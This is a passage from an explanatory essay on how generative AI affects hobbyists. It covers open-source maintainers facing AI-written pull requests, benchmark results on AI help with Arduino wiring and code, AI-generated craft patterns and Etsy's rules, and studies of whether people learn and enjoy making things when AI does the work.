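Schott has gone further with Flue, a framework for building agents. The project automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it is about a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature. The user in Lisbon who reported the crash would benefit, because an agent might fix it the same day. The man who wrote the fix would lose out, because he could still describe the problem but wouldn't get the practice of having his code reviewed or have his name on the code.

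Maintainers could also use AI to review outsiders' code and keep pull requests open to everyone. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs", but a reviewing agent doesn't need to know who wrote the code to find its faults. It could also tell a beginner within minutes what is wrong. Lamb's warning about maintainers who approve code mainly because an agent approved it still applies, and an agent that wrongly closes a good pull request may put its author off contributing for good.

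Money is another obstacle. Vercel can pay for a team of agents, but a hobbyist who maintains a small library would have to buy computing time or rely on free offers that expire.

Chiang would rather bring in more people by treating reviews, tests that reproduce a bug and clear descriptions of problems as contributions in their own right. WordPress, the publishing software, already credits people for reproducing bugs, testing and helping other users, according to LeadDev. This would give beginners a way in that doesn't depend on writing code. However, only 34% of the practitioners surveyed were likely to share out the work of sorting submissions, and Vercel and Astro already have agents reproduce bugs.

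## How has generative AI affected makers of physical things?

Open-source projects rely on maintainers to reject bad work, but a bad circuit or crochet pattern usually fails when somebody tries to make it. By then, they have used up time and materials and may have burned out a part. Researchers have tested AI help with electronics fairly thoroughly, because they can run a model's answer in a simulator or on a real board. Evidence of AI's effect on craft sales is much weaker and comes mostly from marketplace rules and sellers' own accounts.

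### Choosing parts and power

If a beginner asks a chatbot what to buy to make an alarm that sounds when her greenhouse gets too cold, it will probably suggest an Arduino Uno (a cheap circuit board that runs one small program), a temperature sensor, a buzzer and a breadboard, whose rows of connected holes let her join parts without soldering. The list is likely to be right because the project is so common.

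Chatbots can also give useful warnings about electrical limits. Ash and Hu (2026), in *WIP: Chat-Debugging*, followed a final-year electrical engineering student they call Daniel, who used GPT-4o on his course projects. He wrote only that he needed to connect an 11.1-volt lithium battery to an LED. The reply included a warning that too much current would damage the LED, gave the smallest safe resistor as 455 ohms, and suggested a standard 470-ohm one. The 455-ohm figure fits an LED that drops 2 volts and carries 20 milliamps, since (11.1 − 2) / 0.02 = 455. A freshly charged battery of this type supplies 12.6 volts, which would raise the current to about 23 milliamps, but most LEDs would survive that.

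The wrong power supply can destroy an Arduino board. A 9-volt supply suits the power pin on the Due, but the same pin on the MKR WiFi 1010 takes at most 5.5 volts. In *ElecSafety*, Yang, Wang and Liu (2026) turned manufacturers' limits like these into test questions that AI models had to answer with "safe", "hazardous" or "cannot determine". They tested six small models that anyone can download, two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

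Given only the name of the board, the models averaged 41%, below the 48% they would have scored by answering "hazardous" every time. The average rose to 52% when the prompt included the board's limits, and the best single result was 69.5%, from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The models' reasoning was worse than their answers, with only 29 of the 216 explanations that Yang, Wang and Liu checked with a stronger model meeting all the criteria for applying the right limit. The models also did badly when a question left out a decisive fact such as the voltage, as a beginner's question might well do.

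The study tested six models, all far weaker than current commercial ones, so its scores are a poor guide to what the greenhouse owner would get from a paid chatbot. Copying the limits from the board's data sheet into her question is still worthwhile, since that helped most of the models.

A wrong voltage on a small board usually damages only the board. A shorted lithium battery can start a fire, and the risk of injury is greater still if she also has the alarm switch on a heater. She would then need a relay, a switch that the board controls, with mains voltage on one side. Even if the program worked the relay perfectly, a loose mains wire could make the heater's metal case live. *ElecSafety* covers only the limits of the boards themselves, so a perfect score on it wouldn't show that a model could keep her safe here. She would need a qualified person to check the mains side.

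### Wiring

A maker has to work out which breadboard hole each wire goes into. *PCEVAL* (Song, Lee and Jeon, 2026) gave 13 models working code for 50 school-level Arduino projects and asked for the wiring both as a list of connections, such as pin 2 to the sensor's output, and as a full breadboard layout, hole by hole. A simulator then ran each project to see if it worked.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best on both lists and layouts, getting 66.0% of the lists and 45.2% of the layouts right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly matched it on lists (65.6%) but got only 13.6% of the layouts right, and seven of the 13 models scored below 3% on layouts. The models often created pin conflicts, and some made connections that skipped the breadboard. Accuracy fell as layouts became more complex, with o3-mini dropping from 65.0% on the simplest to 25.5% on the hardest.

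A maker would do better to ask a model for a list of connections and choose the breadboard holes herself, though about one in three of the best model's lists was still wrong. Models improve when they are given error reports. After up to five rounds of these, o3-mini's average score across the wiring and coding tasks rose from 61.7% to 76.5%.

The models in this test date from spring 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably do better, but that is hard to confirm because the later benchmarks provide the wiring and require the model to write only the code.

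### Code

In *EmbedAgent*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of about the same age on 126 small tasks, such as a counter that goes up by three at each press of a button, and counted only the first attempt. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 55.6% of the Arduino tasks right when the wiring was supplied and 50.0% when it also had to design the circuit.

The models also had to convert Arduino projects to two other cheap boards popular with hobbyists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on both, scoring 73.8% for the Raspberry Pi Pico and 29.4% for the ESP32. The ESP32 score was low partly because the models had to use the manufacturer's professional toolkit. About 42% of their programs for it contained syntax errors. Many hobbyists program the same board with the simpler Arduino software.

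Some errors would puzzle a beginner. A button's metal contacts bounce when they meet, so a program that doesn't allow for this may count one press as several. Poor handling of bounce caused 43 of the 108 errors in tasks with buttons when the wiring was supplied.

Newer models do much better. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 598 tasks. On the Arduino Uno's chip, they solved between 77% and 98% of the tasks with only the compiler's error messages to guide them, and between 84% and 100% with a simulator in which they could change sensor readings and press buttons. On the ESP32 toolkit, where the older models had failed, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 91% without the simulator and 98% with it. The tasks differ from those in *EmbedAgent*, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but a gap this large can hardly be due to the tasks alone.

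Simulated results seem to hold on real hardware. Zhao and colleagues loaded 60 of the programs onto physical boards, and 59 behaved as the simulator had predicted. The exception was a faulty compass program that worked on real hardware because the board's compass chip was a clone that didn't match the original's data sheet. Hobbyists often buy clones, and the same kind of difference could make a correct program fail. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5's code directly on real boards. On an Arduino, the model completed 37 of 42 tasks correctly on the first attempt, and each of the 42 at least once in five attempts.

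| Test | Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Wang and Liu | Judge whether an operation is safe for the board | Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% |
| Song, Lee and Jeon | List the connections | o3-mini | 66.0% |
| Song, Lee and Jeon | Lay out the breadboard | o3-mini | 45.2% |
| Xu, Zhong and colleagues | Arduino code, wiring supplied | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Arduino code on a real board, wiring supplied | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (only model tested) | 88% |
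| Zhao and colleagues | Code for the Arduino Uno's chip, wiring supplied | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, with a simulator | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% |

Good AI help is also cheap. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the small model GPT-6 Luna solved 89% of all tasks with the simulator, at an average cost of about a quarter of a cent each. The simulator is open source, so a hobbyist could have an agent test a program before buying any parts.

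### Finding the fault

A program can load without errors and still not work, as when the greenhouse alarm's buzzer never sounds. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 99.7% of the programs written by models without access to the simulator compiled, but a fifth of those then failed. One was supposed to read ultraviolet light but always reported zero. Zero is normal indoors, so the fault became apparent only when the agent raised the simulated light level and the reading didn't change.

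The models' success rate rose by only 0.9 percentage points when they could run their programs and read the output, but reached 89.1% when they could also change the inputs. The greenhouse owner can change the input too, by putting the sensor in the fridge.

A maker who suspects a wiring fault may be tempted to send a chatbot a photo. For *Chat Debugging*, Hu and Ash (2026) collected 17 chat logs from students who had 30 minutes to find a circuit fault during a lab exam. The chatbots often included the true cause in their first list of suggestions, but nearly all their factual errors came after students uploaded pictures. In one case, ChatGPT said it was "99% confident" that a student had wired the wrong pins, but the wiring was correct and the fault was a setting on the measuring instrument.

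Photos also lose the circuit's depth. ChatGPT 5.1 told another student that a ground clip was on the positive rail because, from the camera's angle, the clip covered the plus sign. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) points to a related weakness, even with tidy synthetic diagrams of breadboards. Models had to follow each wire and name its coloured dots in order, and they generally became less accurate the further they went. Hu and Ash's logs end in December 2025, so newer models may read photos better. For now, it is safer to type out each connection.

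Generative AI can suggest causes of a hardware fault, but makers still have to test them. When one student asked what was wrong with his amplifier, ChatGPT listed four possible causes, and the fourth was correct. He suspected the connections instead and ran out of time. Daniel could usually fix a software error by pasting the message into the chat, but hardware problems took him much longer. He gave up on one connection problem after ten prompts and an hour because he had no spare cable or second computer to help him isolate the fault.

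Some faults also can't be fixed by changing the code. In Li and colleagues' tests, a 5-volt clock module made a 3.3-volt board unstable, and five attempts at the program didn't solve the problem, even with notes from human experts. Fixing it required a different part or a voltage converter. Daniel still found that the chatbot made debugging less frustrating and gave him more confidence, particularly on tasks he had little experience with. He is one student with several years of training, so a complete beginner may find it harder to tell which suggestions to ignore.

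### Beginners with and without ChatGPT

Johnson, Doss and Estepp (2024), in *Using ChatGPT with Novice Arduino Programmers*, ran an experiment with undergraduates taking an agricultural technology course in autumn 2023. Seventeen students wrote their own Arduino programs, and 16 used ChatGPT 3.5 to write theirs. The two groups' programs scored about the same, and the groups had similar levels of interest in Arduino programming.

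The students who wrote their own programs did better on a test afterwards and were more confident in their ability, both by about three quarters of a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student who wrote their own programs would have beaten roughly three quarters of the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group also made more punctuation errors.

With only 33 students and no test beforehand, chance differences between the groups could account for some of this. ChatGPT 3.5 was also much weaker than current models, which would probably produce better programs than a novice could. That might widen the gap in finished work without helping anyone learn more, though the lack of learning may not matter to the greenhouse owner if she only wants an alarm.

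### Patterns that nobody can make

Craft patterns are instructions, like code, but they can't be tested in a simulator. Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, sells many of them as downloads. In 2024, crochet shoppers complained to NBC News that their patterns produced toys that looked nothing like the pictures, which they suspected were AI-generated. FIT's *Beware of AI-Generated Fake Etsy Products* warns that buyers of downloads can't get a refund under Etsy's policies. They may also have wasted yarn and several evenings of work.

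Bad patterns can hurt honest designers even if no buyer prefers generated patterns. Suppose a working pattern is worth $6 to a buyer, but a third of the patterns on sale don't work and all the listings look alike. A careful buyer would then pay at most $4. A designer who needs $5 a copy to cover testing would leave, and the share of bad patterns would rise.

Morton (2026) reports in *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules* that Etsy's rules of 22 October 2026 ban AI-generated instructions, including sewing and crochet patterns, recipes and woodworking plans. Sellers of patterns must also show an unedited photo of a finished result, so somebody has to make the item rather than just generate a picture of it.

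Etsy still lets sellers offer AI-generated art if they disclose it and prompt each piece individually, but it doesn't say how much human input is enough. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, has compared using new technologies to knitting on a loom instead of by hand. The photo rule also burdens people who have never used AI, because most sellers now need one picture they haven't cropped or brightened.

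Enforcement will be difficult. *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) describes a buyer who paid $4.38 for plans for a picnic table shown in a photo. The plans were for a different table and were free elsewhere, and the photo was used without permission from the furniture company that owned it. It isn't clear whether AI was involved. Software that detects AI images would not have caught this listing, because the photo was real. Long before generative AI, Etsy also had trouble with sellers passing off factory goods as handmade.

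### Are handmade sellers losing sales?

The evidence that AI-generated goods take sales from makers is anecdotal. An artist told NBC News in 2024 that AI-made pet portraits were ranking above hers in searches and selling for a fraction of her price. This is probably common among people who sell pictures, but one account isn't enough to tell how common it is.

Etsy has admitted that many active buyers can't tell which items involve AI. Morton reports that the company ranks this among the top three reasons people don't shop there more often. This suggests that the site has lost some sales because of AI, but it doesn't show which sellers lost them.

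Etsy had 5.8 million active sellers in the third quarter of 2026, 6.5% more than a year earlier, and its number of active buyers was growing again. But the seller count includes people who sell generated work, so it could rise while makers leave. A useful test would follow shops that sold handmade goods before 2022 and compare their sales in categories full of generated work, such as digital portraits, with their sales in categories like pottery.

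Some makers have left Etsy over AI training. On 26 October, Etsy published terms that let it and its partners train AI on members' content. Sataua (2026) reports in *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* that Aaron Millard, who had sold 11,200 cards and gifts there over eight years, deleted his shop just before Christmas. A stationery business with 67,000 sales also closed its shop. Etsy's CEO, Goyal, later promised that the company wouldn't train models to copy sellers' products, but the new terms still allow other training. These shops were established, but they are a handful among millions.

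### Designs for 3D printers

Etsy requires sellers to base 3D prints on their own original designs, according to Value Added Resource's *Etsy Creativity Standards Update June 10, 2025* (2025). A seller who carefully prints and paints a figurine that another maker designed therefore breaks the rule. Yet Etsy's *Our House Rules* counts art that a seller generated with AI prompts as "designed by a seller".

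The evidence from Etsy doesn't show what has happened on Printables, MakerWorld and Thingiverse, where makers share files for 3D printers, many of them free. Attention matters more than sales there, and generated files can compete for it as easily as human-made ones. The harm to users probably depends on the object. A figurine only has to look right, but a bracket has to fit a particular screw and carry a load, and a rendered image can't show whether it will. Someone who prints a bad bracket wastes some plastic and a few hours of printer time, and a shelf mounted on it may later fall.

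Users can add photos of finished prints to other people's designs, and these photos serve much the same purpose as Etsy's photo rule. It is unclear whether generated designs have displaced human ones on these sites. To find out, researchers would need to know what share of new uploads is generated and whether downloads of established designers' work fell faster where that share was highest.

### What a generated file can't replace

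Physical work limits how much generative AI can change making. Claudia Marie Lenart, a needle-felt artist whom Sataua interviewed, takes at least two days to make a wolf. She builds a copper wire frame, layers wool over it, and makes 16 wool nails, dipping their ends in hot beeswax. A model can produce a picture of that wolf in seconds, but a seller who has only the picture has no wolf to ship. A school computing teacher told Song, Lee and Jeon much the same about electronics, saying "it's not like an arm can suddenly pop out" and build the circuit.

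Goyal, Etsy's chief executive, expects human craftsmanship to matter even more as AI makes products easier to copy. This view suits Etsy's business, but it is plausible for buyers who care how an object was made. Not all buyers do. Andrei Hagiu, a business professor at Boston University, told Sataua that a buyer can be perfectly happy without knowing whether something was handmade.

Etsy lets sellers send their designs to outside manufacturers, so a seller can turn a generated picture into a blanket without making anything by hand. Lenart's two days of work make her much less exposed to this competition than an illustrator who sells printed mugs.

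## Do people still learn and enjoy the craft when AI does the making?

The Arduino students who wrote their own programs learned more than those who used ChatGPT, but there were only 33 of them. Researchers have since run larger experiments with programmers. In most of these, people work on the same small problems with and without AI, then take a test of what they know.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

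In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They all used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone could use written instructions and web search. A random half also had a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked.

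Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could explain Trio's concepts, read code and find bugs, but not whether they could write code.

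The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research and employs Tamkin. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Either gap is large, and the result is inconvenient for a company that sells coding tools. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

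The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned from having to fix these errors.

They also watched the AI group's screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people by how they had used the chatbot:

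| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
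| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no chatbot. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So half of the AI group accounted for the whole drop in scores, and asking for explanations seems to have prevented it in the rest. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about concepts may have scored well anyway because they were more curious or able to begin with. The 86% comes from only two people.

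People who typed out the chatbot's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, and took longer.

InfoQ (2026) quotes a reply that the study shows how AI affects people learning something new, not programmers in general. This is true, but the distinction matters little for hobbyists, who spend a lot of their time on things that are new to them. A better objection is that the quiz came straight after about half an hour of tasks. The participants also had little reason to care about Trio, since they were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as they could. Someone who picks a library for their own project would probably pay more attention.

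### Do the differences last?

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 first-year computer science students who completed three short exercises in C. Some students used ChatGPT and the rest used an ordinary web search. The researchers tested them again two days later.

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
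| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Neither group forgot much in two days, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster. Some of the recall questions were about details of the student's own solution, which a student who had pasted it probably wouldn't know. The results are therefore better evidence that students didn't know their own code than that they had become worse programmers. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment in which AI improved Python beginners' code and made no significant difference to what the beginners remembered a week later.

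Those students used a chatbot, but many hobbyists now use agents that edit the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web-based variation on tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half had an agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

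People who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about how their own game worked. Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better because they started with a more complete game. Among people whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

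Among people who used the agent, prior skill made no difference to the quality of the first version, but it still predicted how well they understood the result. Those who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. But the file-by-file group also knew more beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

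Balepur and colleagues accept that understanding may not matter in a project made purely for fun, but add that many beginners take on such projects to get experience. Someone who just wants a website for a band can ask the agent to change it whenever necessary. Someone who made the website in order to learn ends up without the understanding they wanted, and might not notice until the agent is unavailable or can't fix something.

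None of these experiments followed anyone for months, and most of the subjects were students or professionals. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used field data and found that newer cohorts practise differently, in a way consistent with using AI, but it does not show that AI was the cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The trial also tested the same kind of model with extra prompting and guardrails, which any company offering a tutor could add.

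### Adults who had never programmed

These experiments usually compare people using AI with people who would have done the work without it, but many adults would not have. *LearnAI* (2026) describes a university programme in which human tutors help people build things with AI. One education student with no coding background felt "so overwhelmed" when the tutors talked about code. They started her on Lovable, a service that builds apps from plain-language requests, and gradually introduced the tools that programmers use. After more than ten sessions, she was combining these tools on her own and had used them to make the materials for a conference talk.

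The programme chose to tell her success story, and she had a lot of human help. It isn't clear how much code she could read by the end. She did learn how to get software made, which is a different skill from programming. Bergh and Vassar cite research that calls the first skill tool mastery and the second domain mastery. Tool mastery may be enough for someone who wants an app.

AI can also help beginners get past problems that would otherwise have made them quit. Stack Overflow users often closed or ignored beginners' questions. An experiment in which everyone finishes the session can't measure how many people keep programming because a chatbot answered their questions. That number could matter more than a 15-point difference on a quiz, but nobody has measured it.

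### Do programmers enjoy it more or less?

Findings depend on what researchers ask and whom they ask. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed and observed experienced developers who used agents. Survey respondents rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at an average of 5.11 out of 6. One said it was "like rediscovering computers again for the first time". Others said that agents reduced stress or brought them closer to the software they wanted to create. Respondents mostly liked working alongside an agent and making the decisions themselves, rather than handing the work over.

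Developers in another study were much less positive about whether AI made their work more fulfilling. Before the field study in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work" averaged 2.91, and ten people, nearly half, disagreed with it. They rated AI's help higher for monotonous tasks, where the average was 4.50 and every respondent agreed that it helped, than for enjoyable tasks (3.64) or creative ones (3.29).

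In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 71% of the developers surveyed were satisfied or very satisfied with AI coding tools and 11.3% were dissatisfied. Satisfaction ratings like these are often used as a measure of enjoyment, but developers can be satisfied with the tools whether or not they enjoy programming.

These results are compatible, since an agent that takes over the dull parts could make programming more pleasant and still leave the developer with less sense of achievement. But the 5.11 figure comes from people who had chosen to use agents, and anyone who tried them and hated them had probably stopped. The fulfilment study was small, and its question was about work. Neither set of answers came from hobbyists as a group, who have no boss to set their tasks.

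The only randomised evidence here is a by-product of the Trio experiment, in which both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks a lot. About a quarter of the participants also left comments. People without AI left more positive ones and called the tasks fun, while some in the AI group said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. The tasks lasted half an hour and were unfamiliar to everyone, so they may have been more entertaining than a home project is after dozens of evenings.

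Less enjoyment wouldn't necessarily mean fewer contributions to open source. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) pooled earlier studies and found that enjoyment and similar motives were no more strongly related to effort than outside rewards.

### The pleasure of making and the pleasure of having made

Programmers can enjoy some parts of coding more with AI and other parts less, which a single rating of enjoyment hides. In *The Joy of Programming*, Rinaldi (2026) writes that he loved coding for its creativity and problem-solving, and that AI has made the first better and the second significantly worse. In about 1996 he built an online grade book for the woman he later married, and within months it had thousands of users. He kept building things for fun, but he always had more ideas than he had time or skill for. Agents now let him make more of them, but they also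 do the problem-solving he used to enjoy.

Rinaldi is one person, but his account fits the older surveys. Lakhani and Wolf found that many volunteers wrote code because it was intellectually stimulating and many because they needed the software, and people could give both reasons. People who mainly need the software have gained a great deal from AI, but those who mainly want the puzzle may be like von Hippel's crossword addict, handed the completed grid.

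People also differ on which part of programming is dull. In a November 2026 survey of people who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 80.3% said they used them to finish tasks faster and 63.5% to hand off tedious or repetitive work. Half hoped that agents would make development feel less mentally demanding. The blogger Burnout writes in *the golden age of hobbyiest projects?* that writing hobby code was never tedious and that the hard part was thinking about how to solve the problem. Removing the mental demand would remove what Burnout counts as the work, though an agent might also leave more time for thinking if its user wanted that.

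AI probably adds to people's satisfaction with a finished project, but it often makes the work of building it less enjoyable. In the web-game experiment, students who had used the limited chatbot rated their wish to use an agent next time at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for using the chatbot again. They rated the option of switching between the two highest, at 4.1. They wanted to write some of the game themselves, or at least to be able to. One student agreed that the chatbot was good for learning but saw little reason to learn the material if an AI could do the building.

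### Doctorow's case for homemade software

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital rights campaigner, is deeply sceptical of the AI industry but likes vibe coding when people do it for themselves. In *AI and amateurism* (Pluralistic, June 2026), he asks when generated work counts as vernacular, meaning the homespun and idiosyncratic things ordinary people make to suit their own lives.

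Doctorow argues that people know things about their needs that no designer can find out by asking, so the best way to meet those needs is to let people make their own tools. He has long admired HyperCard and Scratch, which let non-programmers build software, and dislikes the iPad because people need a company's permission to make things for it. He puts vibe coding in the same tradition as HyperCard. His example is a journalist who had an AI write an app that sends an alert with the tail number whenever a plane flies over the journalist's house. Doctorow is delighted that the app exists, though he has no use for it himself.

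He thinks whether generated software is acceptable depends on where it goes. He objects to bosses who think a program that runs well for one person on one computer is ready for millions of users, and to people who send generated patches to large open-source projects. The same code can be a good homemade tool but become slop when its maker submits it to somebody else. This distinction is sensible and fits the evidence from open source, where the trouble is that other people have to review generated contributions.

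The evidence supports the factual part of the argument quite well. Von Hippel's research supports the claim that users understand their own needs best, and Willison's 244 tools are the sort Doctorow has in mind. But Willison could already program, so the journalist is better evidence that untrained people can now build such tools. There is still no count of how many have.

Doctorow's point about control is weaker. A HyperCard user owned the program and could open up what they had made. Someone who vibe-codes with a commercial model depends on a subscription and may not be able to read the resulting code, so they can change it only as long as the company lets them. Doctorow answers that people will be able to run models on their own computers, which is already possible with smaller models. In *AI, I tried to love you*, Schneider runs local models for minor tasks but pays for a cloud service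 to run agents, because his own hardware can't run models that are good enough.

Doctorow is less generous to AI-generated pictures. He says they are instantly recognisable and all look the same, whereas early desktop publishing and the early web produced a mess of strange hobbyist designs. He seems to judge a result by whether it reflects the person who wanted it, and the plane alert passes that test even though its maker wrote none of the code.

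### Schneider's cheap prototypes

Nathan Schneider, an academic who studies the cultures and economies around technology, tested the optimistic case on himself. He describes his coding as "good enough to be dangerous", and had built several apps by hand, paying collaborators a few thousand dollars. Using AI agents, he made new prototypes for a few dozen or a few hundred dollars each, and they looked and worked pretty well.

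Almost nobody used the programs Schneider generated with AI. He had become reluctant to promote his work among so many generated apps, and he wonders whether people are now less willing to try experimental ones. He suspects, though he can't verify it, that the bigger reason is that he made the programs alone, and that they were less interesting without other people's ideas. Persuading a collaborator to join a project is one test of whether anyone else cares about it, and agents let people skip that test. Schneider's most successful generated programs were small scripts that only he uses, which is roughly what Doctorow would predict. He decided to do less AI coding and to involve people at the design stage.

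### The argument that effort is the point

Burnout's complaint began with a generated pixel-art map of a city, which Hacker News readers saw as a sign of a golden age of side projects. Some of the map's roads turned into rivers, and a park had become a lake. Burnout, who admires pixel art because it is so hard to do well, asks people with hobby projects, "why do you fixate about results?" A tutor in a paper-making class once passed on the saying that if something doesn't take time, it isn't worth it, and Burnout thinks this applies most of all to hobbies. Burnout has grand ideas that will never be finished, but says of having an AI build them, "They wouldn't be my creations anyway."

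That is partly a preference, which nobody can refute. But people who want the result more than the process aren't making a mistake either, and Burnout's contempt for them is harder to defend. The complaint also includes a factual claim about effort that doesn't quite fit its target. The maker of a similar map described a lot of manual trial and error, which is effort, though not the kind that Burnout respects. The objection seems to be that the maker stopped caring before the edges were right.

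The claim about ownership has some support. Students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of their code their own, compared with 81% for students who searched the web. But 45% is still almost half, and those students were completing set exercises. A hobbyist who thought of the project and rejected several versions before fixing one may feel differently, but researchers haven't asked enough hobbyists to know.

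In *The Craftsman* (2008), the sociologist Richard Sennett defines craftsmanship as the desire to do a job well for its own sake, and includes the programmers who build Linux among his examples. He argues that skill grows through repetition, as a person tries something, meets resistance from the material, and adjusts both the technique and the aim. Well before generative AI, he worried that architects who let computer-aided design software redraw a site might not come to know it as well as they would by drawing it repeatedly by hand. He objects to machines only when people use them in a way that cuts out this learning.

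Sennett's view of how skill develops can be tested, and the Trio experiment supports it. People who met more errors and had to solve them learned more, particularly about finding bugs. But people who used AI and kept asking questions did about as well as those without AI, so the difficulty that helps people learn may be in the thinking rather than the typing. Sennett also claims that doing a job well is worth it for its own sake, which is a value judgment that an experiment can't settle.

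In *Beyond Slop*, Joel Simon, an artist who built the image-breeding site Artbreeder, objects that a prompt assumes the maker already has a complete idea, when most ideas arrive during the making. A potter starts with a vague intuition and finds out what the pot is by handling the clay. Simon sees the value of a drawing in the process of making it, and treats the finished picture as a residue of that process.

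Simon cites Picbreeder, an earlier site where users bred images by picking variations they liked. Researchers later tried and failed to reach the same complex images by aiming a computer directly at them, so at least some results depend on exploring without a fixed target. Simon also claims that a person can revise a prompt a hundred times without reaching anything new. That is a strong claim, and it applies poorly to hobby software, which mostly doesn't need to be new. Willison's tool for reading Bluesky threads took 15 commits, and he presumably worked out what he wanted from it along the way.

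He doesn't think AI has to work like this. Early Artbreeder users found strange hybrids that nobody would have thought to ask for, and several artists got their start there. When the site became popular in 2020, many people used it to recreate existing characters instead.

### What a mentor could see in a mistake

Hobbyists also learn from each other, and AI may be damaging this kind of learning more than anything else that experiments on individuals can't detect. The mentor in Afroz and colleagues' study could once tell from a patch what had confused a newcomer. The mentor wrote that language models now smooth over those gaps in understanding, and asked, "And now am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?"

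A beginner's mistake was useful to both the beginner and the mentor. Suppose a beginner submits a patch that opens a file and never closes it. The mentor can see that the beginner doesn't know about closing files, explain it in two sentences, and have some idea of what to suggest next. If an agent writes the patch, the file gets closed and the patch is better, but the beginner still doesn't know why closing it matters, and the mentor can't see from the patch what to teach. The beginner could ask the agent to explain, but has no reason to suspect there is anything to ask.

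This evidence is limited. Only 19 of the roughly 205 passages that Afroz and colleagues coded were about the wellbeing of maintainers and mentors, and nine of those came from the mentors' emails, which may overrepresent complaints because people write to a mailing list when they are fed up. The problem the mentors describe is plausible, though, and it matches the web-game experiment, where people who used the agent produced equally good first versions regardless of skill, so a mentor could not have told them apart from the code alone.

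Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, writes that open source used to help students and hobbyists learn because experienced maintainers gave them feedback on their code. Lamb now thinks it is a much less valuable way to learn, partly because AI tools have made learning easier than ever and partly because overworked maintainers give slower and less helpful feedback.

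His second reason is well founded. He often receives what look like unedited AI replies to his review comments within minutes, and doubts that either side learns anything from them. New pull requests take so much of his time that established contributors can wait weeks for a review. He used to put newcomers first as an investment in the community, but starting in October 2026 he planned to give priority to people who use the software, past contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history.

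The first reason is weaker. AI makes explanations easy to get, but people who asked the Trio chatbot only about concepts scored about the same as those who had web search and instructions. Shen and Tamkin also note that they didn't compare AI with help from a person, so their experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot can replace a good reviewer. A chatbot can explain a function as well as most people could, but it can't vouch for a newcomer to the rest of the project, and it won't remember what she struggled with two months earlier unless someone has set it up to.

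Lamb concedes that his plan creates a chicken-and-egg problem for people with no record, but he trusts motivated ones to find a way. The man with the accented folders might, since he uses the program, which puts him in Lamb's first group, and he can explain the bug he ran into. A student who wants to learn by fixing someone else's software, but has no need of her own for the fix, is worse off. It is hard to blame Lamb, because reviewing pull requests from people who have no interest in the answer doesn't teach anybody either. Curl is still gaining contributors, so this may not happen everywhere.

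### Can people simply go without it?

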